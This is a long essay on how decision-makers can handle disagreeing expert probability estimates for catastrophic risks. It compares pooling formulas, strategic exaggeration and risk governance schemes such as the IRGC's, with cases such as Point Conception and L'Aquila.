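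Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite research on a "wet bias" in public weather forecasts, where forecasters can report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. If E did the same, the linear pool would rise from 1.3% to 5.3%.

Inflation forecasts from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee show evidence of distortion in both directions. All members submit forecasts, but only some can vote. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who favoured higher rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, and non-voters who favoured lower rates forecast less. He concludes that non-voters used their forecasts to influence policy.

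The members may also have been sincere, since people who expect more inflation have good reason to want higher rates. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC*, found a similar pattern among voting members. Those who voted for a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation. *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, by Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, traces members' leanings to the inflation they have lived through, which also suggests sincere belief. Sincerity alone doesn't easily explain the differences that Tillmann found between voters and non-voters, so his evidence is some reason to suspect distortion, but we can't use it to judge whether any particular forecast is honest.

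Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to understate their predictions, erring "on the side of least drama". In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge some overestimates, such as the first IPCC report's projection of warming. They suggest that scientists value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Some may also fear accusations of alarmism.

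But low predictions don't prove that anyone held back, because the scientists may have believed them. Brysse and colleagues accept other possible causes, such as the difficulty of predicting a system that doesn't respond in proportion to what drives it. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls their examples "weak tea". He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer what they can quantify and need to give better caveats. He also points to scientists who predicted dramatic changes on weak grounds, including the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice and, in 2008, imminent global cooling.

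A fellow scientist, signing as Stefan, replied under the post that such people are exceptions. In his view, scientists who take bold positions risk ridicule and lost credibility, and reports written by consensus drift towards what most of their authors can accept. Settling the argument would require comparing what scientists privately believed with what they published. Even without that comparison, it makes sense for a decision-maker to ask scientists what their figure excludes and whether the omission probably makes it too high or too low. This applies whether the scientists are holding back or leaving out what they can't model.

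The evidence doesn't support a standard correction. Automatically lowering high estimates would be right for the rain forecasts but would make the errors in the sea-level projections worse.

### Choosing a defence

The simplest defence is to change the formula. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, which gives 0.53% in the safeguard example. In the table's three middle columns, A to D report honestly. The last column shows how many experts can guarantee a purchase by reporting 100%. For the geometric pool, this assumes that nobody reports exactly zero.

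| Rule | E reports 5% | E reports 20% | E reports 100% | Experts needed to guarantee a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.3% | 4.3% | 20.3% | 1 |
| Geometric pool | 0.30% | 0.42% | 100% | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.53% | 0.53% | 0.53% | 2 |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3 |

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, give a theoretical case for trimming. In their model, some experts are honest, but up to k are adversaries who know the truth, can collude, and can report whatever they like. If the adversaries are a small enough share of the panel and the decision-maker wants to minimise the absolute error, the best rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. But the model assumes that reports are either "high" or "low" and that the honest experts are equally accurate, and neither assumption holds for the safeguard panel.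 When Guo and Kong allowed more varied information and reports, they found that a small group of adversaries could do serious damage.

Trimming also protects only against the expert who gives the most extreme estimate. If E honestly reports 20%, the decision-maker drops that figure, and D can push the trimmed mean above 2% by reporting anything over 5.4%. The median is safer here because D cannot raise it above 0.5%.

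All formulas of this kind treat an honest 20% and an exaggerated 20% alike, so a decision-maker who uses one to neutralise an exaggerator will also ignore a pessimist who is right. Ignoring a correct pessimist is much worse than heeding an exaggerator. If the true probability is 20%, going without the safeguard adds 180 units to the expected loss, whereas if it is 0.5%, buying the safeguard adds only 15. A decision-maker who considers only these two possibilities should therefore buy unless they are at least about 92% sure that E is wrong, and they can't learn that from a formula.

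They need information about E as well as E's estimate, and a declaration of interests is an easy first step. At Point Conception, the consultants who worked for the terminal's developer gave the lower estimate, which is a reason to check their assumptions, though not proof of bias. Excluding everyone with a stake would often leave too few people who know the subject, as Boutilier points out for advice within organisations. Disclosure also wouldn't expose E, whose only interest is a sincere wish to prevent the catastrophe.

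Written reasons do more to prevent this kind of exaggeration. To turn 5% into 20%, E would have to make some step in the causal chain look about four times as likely, and the other experts could challenge that step. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) adds that reasons show which experts rely on the same information, so that nobody counts it twice. It proposes that experts report in turn to a supervisor who commits in advance to ignoring any report without reasons. Each expert's pay depends on how much their report improves the supervisor's forecast. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but only if the experts have no preference about the outcome and someone eventually observes that outcome.

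It also helps to separate estimating from advocacy. The organiser can ask E for a probability and, on another form, for a recommendation and the reasons for it. E can then write "5%, and you should buy" without adjusting the number to support the recommendation. Tillmann's non-voters had no vote through which to express their policy views, which suggests why this might work. For an important decision, the organiser can also give the two jobs to different people and not tell the estimators which answer would trigger the purchase.

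A sensible procedure is to calculate both the linear pool and the median, and to investigate whenever they fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. They do in the safeguard example, almost entirely because of E's estimate. Before choosing between them, the decision-maker should have someone without a stake in the purchase examine E's reasons and, just as closely, the sceptics' reasons for thinking the catastrophe so unlikely.

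## Classifying the disagreement and choosing who takes part in the decision

The subject of the disagreement determines who should examine the experts' reasons and who should then help to decide. An engineer can investigate how often ships collide near a gas terminal, but has no special authority on whether the neighbours should have to live with the danger. Scholars of risk governance, who study how societies decide about risk, have therefore tried to sort risks into types and match each type to a procedure.

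The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation, published one such scheme in 2005. A team led by the sociologist Ortwin Renn developed it, and IRGC (2017) presents a revised version.

### Four types of risk

The scheme sorts risks by what people know and agree about them. A simple risk has obvious causes and little remaining uncertainty, and nobody disputes the goals. It can still be large, as with car accidents. A complex risk, such as the failure of a power grid, has so many interacting causes that it is hard to trace the harm to any of them. Experts may disagree about it, but research and better models usually help. A risk is uncertain when the data or the theory are too poor to support a reliable estimate, as with the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species.

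A risk is ambiguous when people accept the same findings but still have legitimate disagreements. Renn (2008), in *White Paper on Risk Governance*, distinguishes two forms. Interpretive ambiguity is disagreement about what a finding means. If electromagnetic radiation intensifies brain activity, some scientists may call that harm and others a harmless bodily response. Normative ambiguity is disagreement about what is tolerable, as with nuclear power.

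Each type calls for a wider circle of participants than the one before it:

| Type | Who takes part | Their task | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Agency staff and directly affected groups | Apply existing rules | Routine regulation, such as compulsory seat belts |
| Complex | Also outside scientists and others with relevant knowledge | Find the best estimate | Weigh risks against benefits and add safety margins |
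| Uncertain | Also the main groups with a stake | Agree how much extra protection to pay for | Take small, reversible steps and prepare for surprises |
| Ambiguous | Also the wider public | Discuss what the problem is and which values matter | Citizen panels and other public deliberation |

If the safeguard example involves a complex risk, the decision-maker should keep working on the five experts' estimates. If it involves an uncertain risk, more work on them may achieve little. The people who would pay for the safeguard and those it would protect then have to say whether they would accept a certain loss of 20 units to avoid an expected loss of anywhere from 0.1 to 200.

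Renn had worked out the main idea earlier with Andreas Klinke. They wrote about classifying risks in *Prometheus Unbound* (1999), and the subtitle of their *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002) lists three strategies: risk-based, precaution-based and discourse-based (using organised discussion). By 2003, according to NutraIngredients' *Managing risk, the best approach for Europe?* (2003), Renn was recommending five, having added routine management for mundane risks and prevention for imminent danger. The 2005 scheme has four types, and none depends on how urgent the danger is.

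### Two meanings of "ambiguity"

Decision theorists use "ambiguity" to mean not knowing which probabilities apply. In the IRGC scheme, that condition is a form of uncertainty. Renn concedes in a footnote that other writers use the word differently, and a case can easily be ambiguous in one sense but not the other.

The safeguard example has ambiguity in the decision theorist's sense, because the credible probabilities run from 0.01% to 20%, but not in the IRGC's sense, as long as everyone agrees on what the experts' findings mean and how bad the loss would be. If all five experts instead agreed on 1%, but one group thought the loss would be ten times as bad as another group did, the first group's break-even probability would be 0.2% instead of 2%, and the ambiguity would be purely normative. Better evidence about the probability would then end the groups' dispute only if it moved the estimate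 above 2% or below 0.2%.

An organiser who confuses disagreements about facts with disagreements about values may keep commissioning studies to settle a conflict of values, or ask a citizens' panel to estimate a failure rate. Renn describes something like the first mistake in the European debate about genetically modified food. Surveys found that people doubted whether rich countries needed such food, feared losing control over what they ate and objected to tampering with nature. A lower estimate of the health risk would not have addressed these concerns.

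### Stirling's matrix and the case for plural advice

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, sorts problems by whether we have a sound basis for the probabilities, and by whether we know the possible outcomes and agree on how to describe and compare them.

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes unknown or contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
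| **No sound basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Point Conception was a case of uncertainty in Stirling's sense, because everybody could describe a burning gas cloud but nobody had an accident record from which to work out its probability. His "ambiguity" is close to the IRGC's and means that people can be sure something will happen and still disagree about whether it counts as harm. The worst case is ignorance, in which nobody has thought of the outcome at all. The manufacturers who first put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators couldn't have given a probability for damage to the ozone layer for this reason.

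The IRGC scheme treats ignorance as one component of uncertainty, while Stirling makes it a separate category. The separate category is useful for catastrophes, because a panel can give careful probabilities for every danger on its list while the real danger is missing from the list. No method of pooling those probabilities corrects for the omission, so it makes more sense to watch for surprises and avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse.

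In *Uncertainty*, Stirling warns that officials under pressure to justify their decisions tend to present all four conditions as risk, with precise probabilities. He wants scientific advice to be plural, setting out the competing expert views, and conditional, stating the assumptions each view depends on. In *Risky Advice*, he argues that regulators of toxic substances, genetically modified crops and energy technologies would often do better to accept that experts disagree and document why. He thinks they could still reach decisions, possibly more efficiently.

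Officials can drop scientists' caveats when they pass advice on to the public, as happened before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy. Six days before the earthquake, members of a national commission met local officials to discuss a series of small tremors. According to IRGC, the scientists told the officials that the evidence was uncertain. The officials then urged residents to stay calm and told them the scientists had concluded that a major earthquake was not impending.

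A minister who receives several views may pick whichever is convenient. Stirling accepts that plural advice can be manipulated, but in remarks quoted by *News & Views item* (2011) he says that "single definitive representations of science" are the most vulnerable, and that plural advice can make the political pressure easier to see. This seems right for the safeguard example. A minister who wants to avoid the expense can cite A's 0.01%, but E's 20% is on the same page. If the panel had published only its median of 0.5%, the minister could have cited that without having to explain why they set aside the 20%.

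### Point Conception under each type

If California had used the IRGC scheme for the gas terminal, it could not reasonably have classified the terminal as a simple risk, because the consultants' estimates differed by a factor of 450.

The dispute about ship collisions fits the complex type. The state would have invited more outside specialists, such as harbour pilots and meteorologists, and asked for their best estimate of the collision rate in different weather. Renn thinks the assessors should then take the lead in judging whether the risk is acceptable, if little uncertainty remains.

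The chance that a person caught in the gas cloud would ignite it looks more like an uncertain risk. Two teams' guesses differed by a factor of forty, and a third would have added little. The state would instead have asked the experts how bad the worst accident could be, whether anyone could contain it and what would give early warning. Residents, the company and the shippers would then have discussed how much extra protection to pay for, with officials rather than assessors leading the judgement.

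Other questions were normative, such as whether California needed the terminal and whether it was fair to expose a few households to danger so that customers elsewhere could have gas. The wider public has as good a claim as any engineer to answer these, so the experts' job would be to explain the options and their likely effects.

The type of disagreement also affects who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. When officials go by the best estimate, opponents of the terminal have to show that the estimate is too low. When officials insist on small, reversible steps, the company has to show that it could stop or undo each one. That is difficult for a gas terminal, because the company spends most of the money before the first ship arrives. And if the objection is that nobody needs the terminal, the company cannot answer it with a safety study.

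Classifying each question within a dispute therefore seems better than classifying the dispute as a whole. IRGC accepts that most risks mix several types and suggests choosing participants according to the dominant one. At Point Conception, following this advice could have meant asking a citizens' panel about collision rates or engineers about fairness.

European law on genetically modified crops now partly separates the questions. The European Commission initially took a precautionary approach. Since 2015, a directive has allowed member states to restrict or prohibit the cultivation of crops the EU has already authorised. A government can therefore refuse a crop without reversing the EU's decision for everyone else.

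### Recording a minority opinion

For complex risks, Renn recommends Delphi surveys and consensus workshops. These methods help a panel find common ground, but they can hide a dissenting view that would change the decision. If the five experts in the safeguard example had to agree on one sentence, they might write that the probability was "most likely 1% or less". The decision-maker would go without the safeguard and might never hear of E's estimate of 20%.

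A minority report prevents this. E would state the estimate, the step in the causal chain where E departs from the others, and the evidence that would change E's mind. The majority would write a reply, and the decision-maker would receive both, with the number of experts on each side. E would not have to persuade the other experts, because the safeguard is worth buying if the decision-maker gives E's figure as little as 9% of the weight and divides the rest equally among the others.

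Published dissent need not prevent a decision. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes each member's vote on interest rates and the dissenters' reasons, and it still sets a rate at every meeting.

Minority reports can expose named dissenters to pressure from employers or colleagues, which is a reason to let them write anonymously. A lobbyist can also quote one dissenter to suggest that the field is evenly split. Reporting how many experts are on each side makes that harder, and the credibility screen should already have excluded anyone who cannot state a mechanism.

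A minority report on a normative question should identify whose interests the majority has neglected or which consequence the majority has undervalued, and should leave out probabilities.

### How agencies have used the scheme

IRGC lists several public bodies that have drawn on its framework. The Health Council of the Netherlands adopted its description of risk governance in a 2006 report on nanotechnology, and the US Department of Homeland Security used its definitions to check a risk lexicon in 2010. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the framework in 2012, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff relied on it for some of the basic concepts in a 2016 manual. An EU-funded research project also adapted it for the European Food Safety Authority.

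This is weak evidence that the scheme works. IRGC compiled the list itself, and most entries are about borrowed definitions and concepts. They do not show that an agency invited different people because it had classified a risk as ambiguous, or that its decisions improved as a result.

IRGC's examples of participation, such as the North Sea herring fishery, are more informative. The fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were low. When similar signs appeared in 1995, the regulators involved the fishermen and the industry in the decision and quickly imposed quotas. The stock recovered by 2003 without the fishery having to close. But the regulators had also learned from the first collapse how herring stocks behave, so it is hard to tell how much participation contributed. A proper test would compare similar disputes handled with and without the scheme.

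### Delay

Public deliberation takes time, during which a community without a safeguard remains exposed. IRGC itself warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which a process includes so many people that it never reaches a decision. It recommends keeping the process small for simple risks and widening it only when the type of risk requires it.

Wide participation can be quick. According to IRGC, industrial, scientific and political groups worked out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances together, and governments signed it only two years after scientists established in 1985 that CFCs were responsible for the damage. Excluding people can cause delay. Operators who planned to test hydraulic fracturing for gas in Germany underestimated the importance of local communities, and cancelled their plans after those communities mobilised against the pilot projects.

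IRGC chose these cases, so they show only that deliberation can be quick and that exclusion can backfire. If the danger may be close, the decision-maker should set a deadline for the discussion and put temporary protection in place until then.

### Disputes about the classification

The types overlap enough that Renn's own examples are hard to keep apart. His 2003 list, also reported in Times Higher Education's *The precautionary principle*, assigned "green biotechnology" to precaution and "genetic engineering" to discourse, although green biotechnology consists largely of the genetic engineering of plants. Marjolein van Asselt, another risk scholar, criticised the scheme in 2005 for tying each type too rigidly to one form of discussion. Renn replies that the types are ideal cases meant to give general orientation and should not be treated as a strict recipe.

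Somebody has to classify the risk, and the classification affects who gets a say. The foreword to the European Commission's *Goverscience seminar on inclusive risk governance* (2009) includes the remark that "defining risk is an expression of power". A company may call its product a complex risk, which would leave the decision mostly to specialists, while its opponents call it an ambiguous one and demand a public debate.

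Renn would give the choice to a screening board of risk assessors, officials and key stakeholders, including industry and campaign groups. The board would classify the risk before the assessment starts and could reclassify it as evidence comes in. If the members could not agree, they might still compromise on close monitoring and reversible measures.

A board like this makes the choice visible, which is better than an official making it alone, but the parties will now fight over seats on the board. The board also has to judge how uncertain a risk is before anyone has assessed it, so its first classification should be easy to change.

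### Manufactured doubt

If the type of risk determines the procedure, people with money at stake have a reason to try to get a risk reclassified. For example, Renn classes the known health risks of smoking as simple, which means routine regulation is enough, but tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence. A 1969 memo from one of them, Brown & Williamson, described doubt as "our product". While officials believed the science was unsettled, they had a reason to fund more research instead of regulating.

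Doubt can also hurt a company that must show a new product is safe before selling it. The company wants the risk to look simple, and its opponents gain by making it look uncertain. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* describes pressure on all sides to present uncertainties as neat, objective risks, which can reassure the public and protect business as usual. Officials therefore have to look for hidden doubt as well as invented doubt.

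Making a panel look divided is easier than changing its average. In the safeguard example, a party that wanted to avoid the purchase would have to add six more experts, all reporting zero, to bring the linear pool below 2%. But one well-publicised sceptic might persuade officials that a simple risk had become an uncertain one.

An expert's funding does not show whether their doubt is genuine, because neither payment nor sincerity determines whether an expert is right. It is more useful to apply the credibility screen to every dissenter, ask what evidence would change their mind, and see whether they change it when that evidence arrives. Officials have no reason to reopen the decision if the new doubt would not move any credible estimate across the break-even probability.

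The decision-maker can also reduce the incentive to prolong a dispute. If a regulator announces that temporary protection will stay in place until the dispute is resolved, a company that dislikes the protection gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. The company's opponents might then want to prolong it, so the regulator should also set a date for reviewing the evidence and say in advance what findings would end the protection.

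## Representing the disagreement as an average or a range

If the organiser has examined everybody's reasons and E still sincerely believes the probability is 20%, the decision-maker can reduce the five credences to one number or keep them as a range. Reducing them to one number also requires choosing a formula, which affects the decision. The linear pool is 4.3%, which is high enough to justify buying the safeguard, but the geometric pool is 0.42%, which is too low.

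### The case for one number

In standard decision theory, we choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A single choice requires only one probability of catastrophe. If the decision-maker thinks the five experts are equally likely to be right, the expected loss without the safeguard is the average of 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 200, or about 43 units. Multiplying the linear pool by the loss of 1,000 gives the same answer, because expected loss is proportional to probability. The spread of the estimates makes no difference to this calculation.

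The philosopher John Broome defends this approach for climate policy, where firm probabilities are scarce. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill report in *Climate Change Assessments* that he thinks policymakers should keep to expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values".

Averaging also tends to reduce error. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the squared error of the average estimate equals the average of the experts' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates, so it can never exceed the experts' average squared error. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the five experts' average Brier penalty will be 0.0080 and the linear pool's will be 0.0019. The guarantee is modest, since A, B, C and D would each still do better than the pool. The benefit also depends on the experts making different mistakes. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*,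 advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy.

### Linear pool or geometric pool

The philosopher Toby Ord favours the linear pool when the probability will go into an expected-value calculation. Suppose I can choose between 10 units for certain and a gamble that pays 500 units. One expert puts the probability of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25 units, so I should take it. The geometric pool is about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5 units, so I should take the certain 10 instead.

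Suppose the second expert says one in a billion instead. The linear pool hardly moves, but the geometric pool falls to about one in 95,000, so the gamble would be worth less than 10 units even if it paid 500,000. Ord finds this crazy, because he would take a gamble with a prize that large if one of two experts gave it a 10% chance, however low the other expert's estimate was. The same arithmetic applies to losses, so under the geometric pool one extremely confident sceptic can block almost any precaution.

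Defenders of the geometric pool reply that a careful person doesn't say "one in a billion" without very strong evidence, so the figure deserves a lot of influence. That is reasonable for forecasters who have a good record and would lose their reputation if they were wrong. Ord answers that scientists often calculate a tiny number from a model and report it as the probability, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. The consultants' figures for Point Conception seem to be an example, because Stoto's colleagues gave much higher figures, partly because they counted sabotage.

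The linear pool can be badly wrong when one estimate is far too high. In the discussion under the post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make lottery tickets a bargain. Another reader describes a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person's estimate is the better one. Nine people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence from the sequence's length and say one in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says one in ten. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can be right in both cases, so the decision-maker has to consider the reasons behind the estimates.

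The post itself raises a more technical objection to averaging log-odds. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, a total of only 97.5%, whereas averaging the probabilities always gives a total of 100%. We can rescale the log-odds results to 100%, but then our estimate for the first event depends on whether we also asked about the other two.

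The geometric pool has the better record in ordinary forecasting. Readers who replied to the post point out that on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median and the average of log-odds have consistently beaten the average of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Part of the reason may be random error near the ends of the scale. Someone whose considered view is 0.1% can easily overshoot by two percentage points but can't undershoot by that much, so errors push an average of small probabilities upwards. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that this doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of log-odds. It also gives a second reason for moving averages towards 0 or 1. Each forecaster gives a less extreme probability because they know others have evidence they lack. Experts who have already shared their evidence have much less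 reason to do this.

The best formula therefore depends on how the experts' information is related. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) examines how well forecasts can be combined when nobody knows this. Suppose two experts each see one of two randomly set switches, and a lamp is on only when the switches are in different positions. Each expert says 50%, although together they know the answer. In a case like this, no formula does better than always saying 50%. If one expert knows everything the other knows and more, the simple average can have an expected squared error up to 0.0625 above that of a fully informed forecaster, and the best possible formula can keep this excess below about 0.023. These results assume that the experts started with the same assumptions about the world, but people who persistently disagree often didn't.

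The linear pool works best when one expert's model is roughly right and we don't know whose. The geometric pool works better when every expert is well calibrated and has weighed all the considerations, including the others' views. Persistent disagreement about an unprecedented catastrophe usually looks more like the first case, so the linear pool seems better for a one-off purchase, although its accuracy depends on how well the experts are weighted.

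### What an average loses when the risk repeats

The calculation changes when the danger recurs every year. Suppose two equally weighted experts estimate the yearly hazard, the chance of the catastrophe in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. One says 20% and the other says 0.1%. If the hazard h is constant, the risk over ten years is 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰.

| | Expert at 20% | Expert at 0.1% | Both views kept, equal starting weights | Constant hazard of 10.05% |
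|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over ten years | 89% | 1% | 45% | 65% |
| Yearly hazard after five safe years | 20% | 0.1% | 5% | 10.05% |

Averaging the hazards and then projecting the result forward gives 65%, while projecting each view forward and then averaging gives 45%. The second answer is right for somebody who thinks either expert could be correct. If the first year passes safely, the lower hazard becomes more likely to be the true one, so the second year looks less dangerous than the first. The first method leaves this out because it keeps the hazard constant at 10.05%.

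Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. Weighted equally, their estimates average 10.05%. The first expert's estimate implies a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of five safe years, and the second's implies a 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, chance. If five safe years pass, Bayes' rule reduces the first expert's weight from 50% to 33/(33 + 99.5), or about 25%. The combined annual risk is then about a quarter of 20% plus three-quarters of 0.1%, or about 5%. The 10.05% average alone isn't enough to calculate this change, because two experts who both said 10.05% would have the same average and no reason to change it.

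Ord gives a similar example about how long an institution will last. One expert puts its yearly chance of failure at 10% and so expects it to last 10 years, while another puts it at 0.1% and expects 1,000 years. The average of the two lifetimes is 505 years, but the average yearly chance of failure is 5.05%, which gives an expected lifetime of only about 20 years.

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer who has run many surveys of expert judgement, says that analysts should definitely not combine experts' probability distributions if the result will go into a non-linear model (one whose output isn't proportional to its input). Ten-year risk is a non-linear function of yearly hazard, and most calculations about growth, spread or survival are also non-linear.

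As Stoto pointed out, we learn little from safe years when both experts' estimates of the annual risk are tiny. If the experts had said 0.1% and 0.001% a year, five safe years would have lowered the first expert's weight only from 50% to 49.9%.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose a test gives a warning, and all five safeguard experts agree that this warning is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The decision-maker can update the old pooled probability, or let each expert update and then pool again. With the geometric pool, both methods raise the probability from 0.42% to 4.0%, because multiplying every expert's odds by ten also multiplies the pooled odds by ten. With the linear pool, updating the old 4.3% gives 31%, but averaging the experts' updated probabilities gives 17%.

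Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, uses "commutativity" for the condition that averaging the experts' probabilities and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then averaging. Statisticians have discussed this condition under names such as "external Bayesianity", and several economists have treated it as a requirement of rationality, which would favour the geometric pool. Yang argues that the order should sometimes matter, because new evidence can also reveal which experts predict poorly.

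In Yang's example, Alice and Bob advise on a possible disease outbreak. Alice gives 90% to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. A decision-maker who meets them only now, and finds them equally credible, should be evenly split between mild and severe. But a decision-maker who heard their original forecasts should trust Bob more, because he expected an outbreak and Alice thought it unlikely. Averaging the original forecasts and then updating on the news of an outbreak gives a 91% chance that it is severe.

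The same thing happens in the test of the safeguard. E thought a warning much more likely than the others did, so when a warning comes, E's weight in the linear pool should rise from 20% to about 40%. Averaging the new credences with the old equal weights leaves out this increase, so it yields only 17%.

Yang proposes a weaker requirement. Whether we pool the experts' probabilities before or after updating on evidence should make no difference when the experts had agreed on the probability of every outcome that the evidence rules out. In that case they had also agreed on how likely the evidence was, so we can't learn from it which expert predicts better. The linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, meets this requirement. Yang also proves that a decision-maker who requires full commutativity, meaning that the order never matters, and two conditions about respecting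 unanimous experts must always follow the same expert.

The geometric pool must therefore break one of the unanimity conditions. For example, two experts might both put the chance of a mild accident at 40%, with one giving the remaining 60% to no accident and the other giving it to a severe accident. The geometric pool over the three outcomes then puts the mild accident at 100%, because each of the other two outcomes was given a probability of zero by one of the experts. I would find it hard to act on that figure when both experts had said 40%.

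In practice, the organiser should ask the experts to predict interim events as well as the catastrophe, and keep the original answers. Without them, nobody can tell later whose expectations the evidence has borne out. (A later section deals with weighting models by their past performance.)

### The case against combining rival models

David Keith, a climate researcher who has worked with Morgan, argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that combining expert judgments is rarely appropriate when experts disagree about how the system works, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If four out of five physicists hold one theory, that doesn't make the theory 80% likely.

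Morgan's advice on choosing a panel strengthens this point. Like Stoto, he wants the panel to include all the major schools of thought, which leaves the organiser to decide how many seats each school gets. If the organiser of the safeguard panel invited a second member of E's school, who also said 20%, the linear pool would rise from 4.3% to 6.9% without anybody making a new argument.

Morgan also warns that when experts use very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. Nobody on the safeguard panel believes anything close to 4.3%. This does little harm in a yes-or-no purchase, but it can matter a great deal when the decision-maker must choose how large a precaution to take. Suppose one expert expects the sea to rise by 20 centimetres and another by two metres. A wall built for the average of 1.1 metres would be far too high if the first were right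 and too low if the second were. Morgan therefore prefers showing the range of expert judgement. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests running the analysis separately on each expert's judgements to see how the results differ.

I don't think this rules out averages. A minister who receives five separate analyses still has to act, and will probably weigh them informally, perhaps giving most weight to the last person they spoke to. An average with stated weights at least lets other people object to the weights. But Keith and Morgan are right that the weights are a judgement somebody has to defend, and that counting the experts on each side doesn't replace that judgement.

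### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

If one person thinks a claim is 20% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely, the group's opinion might be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* treats using one as a distinct way to pool opinions.

Bradley and colleagues use two coins to explain why we might represent uncertainty with a set of probabilities. We know nothing about the first coin, and we have seen the second land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. If we had to give a single probability of heads, we might say 50% for both. But we have no evidence for that figure for the first coin, so a set of probabilities, perhaps every value from 0 to 1, describes our position better. Many people would also rather bet on the second coin, although someone who maximises expected utility and assigns 50%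 to both has no reason to prefer it.

The IPCC, the climate panel mentioned earlier, uses a practical version of this idea, with one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Each phrase on the likelihood scale stands for a range of probabilities. In the fifth assessment report, "likely" meant 66–100%, "very unlikely" meant 0–10% and "extremely unlikely" meant 0–5%. The phrases need fixed meanings because people understand them so differently. Morgan found that when members of the executive committee of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board put numbers on "likely", the lowest probability they thought the word could cover varied by four orders of magnitude.

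The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The level depends on the amount, quality and variety of the evidence, and on how well the sources agree. The report stated with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was extremely unlikely to warm the world by less than 1°C in the long run. It stated with only medium confidence that warming above 6°C was very unlikely. A policymaker can see from this that further research is more likely to overturn the second finding.

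Disagreement lowers confidence without necessarily changing the likelihood. If a group of experts all say a coin has a 50% chance of heads, we can be more confident in that figure than if half of them say zero and half say 100%. But we can't use confidence levels as weights in an average, because they are only ranked, and nobody has said how much more "high" is than "medium". Some decision theorists instead match a wider range of probabilities to each higher level of confidence. A later section explains how to choose between these nested ranges.

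The IPCC's likelihood phrases are too coarse for many decisions about catastrophes. In the safeguard example, "extremely unlikely" covers both 0.01% and 4%, which are on opposite sides of the 2% break-even probability. The IPCC's separate confidence scale is still worth borrowing if the numbers appear next to the words.

### Problems with ranges

A range can be too wide to guide action. The safeguard range runs from 0.01% to 20%, and if it had to include every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, it could easily run from nearly zero to nearly one. Bradley and colleagues note that applying a cautious rule to such a wide range can lead to excessive caution. They suggest leaving out probabilities that are implausible though not contradicted by the evidence, and opinions in which the decision-maker has no confidence. The credibility screen does this for experts' views. If the range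 still includes the break-even probability, the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing within it. I think it is better to know this than to obscure it by averaging.

The endpoints also depend on who was asked. A sixth expert who said 50% would raise the top of the range from 20% to 50% and the linear pool from 4.3% to 12%. This average tends to settle as the panel grows, but the range can only stay the same or widen, so an organiser who consults more people can seem to know less. With a large panel, it helps to report the interval that contains the middle 80% of estimates alongside the full range, but five estimates are too few for that.

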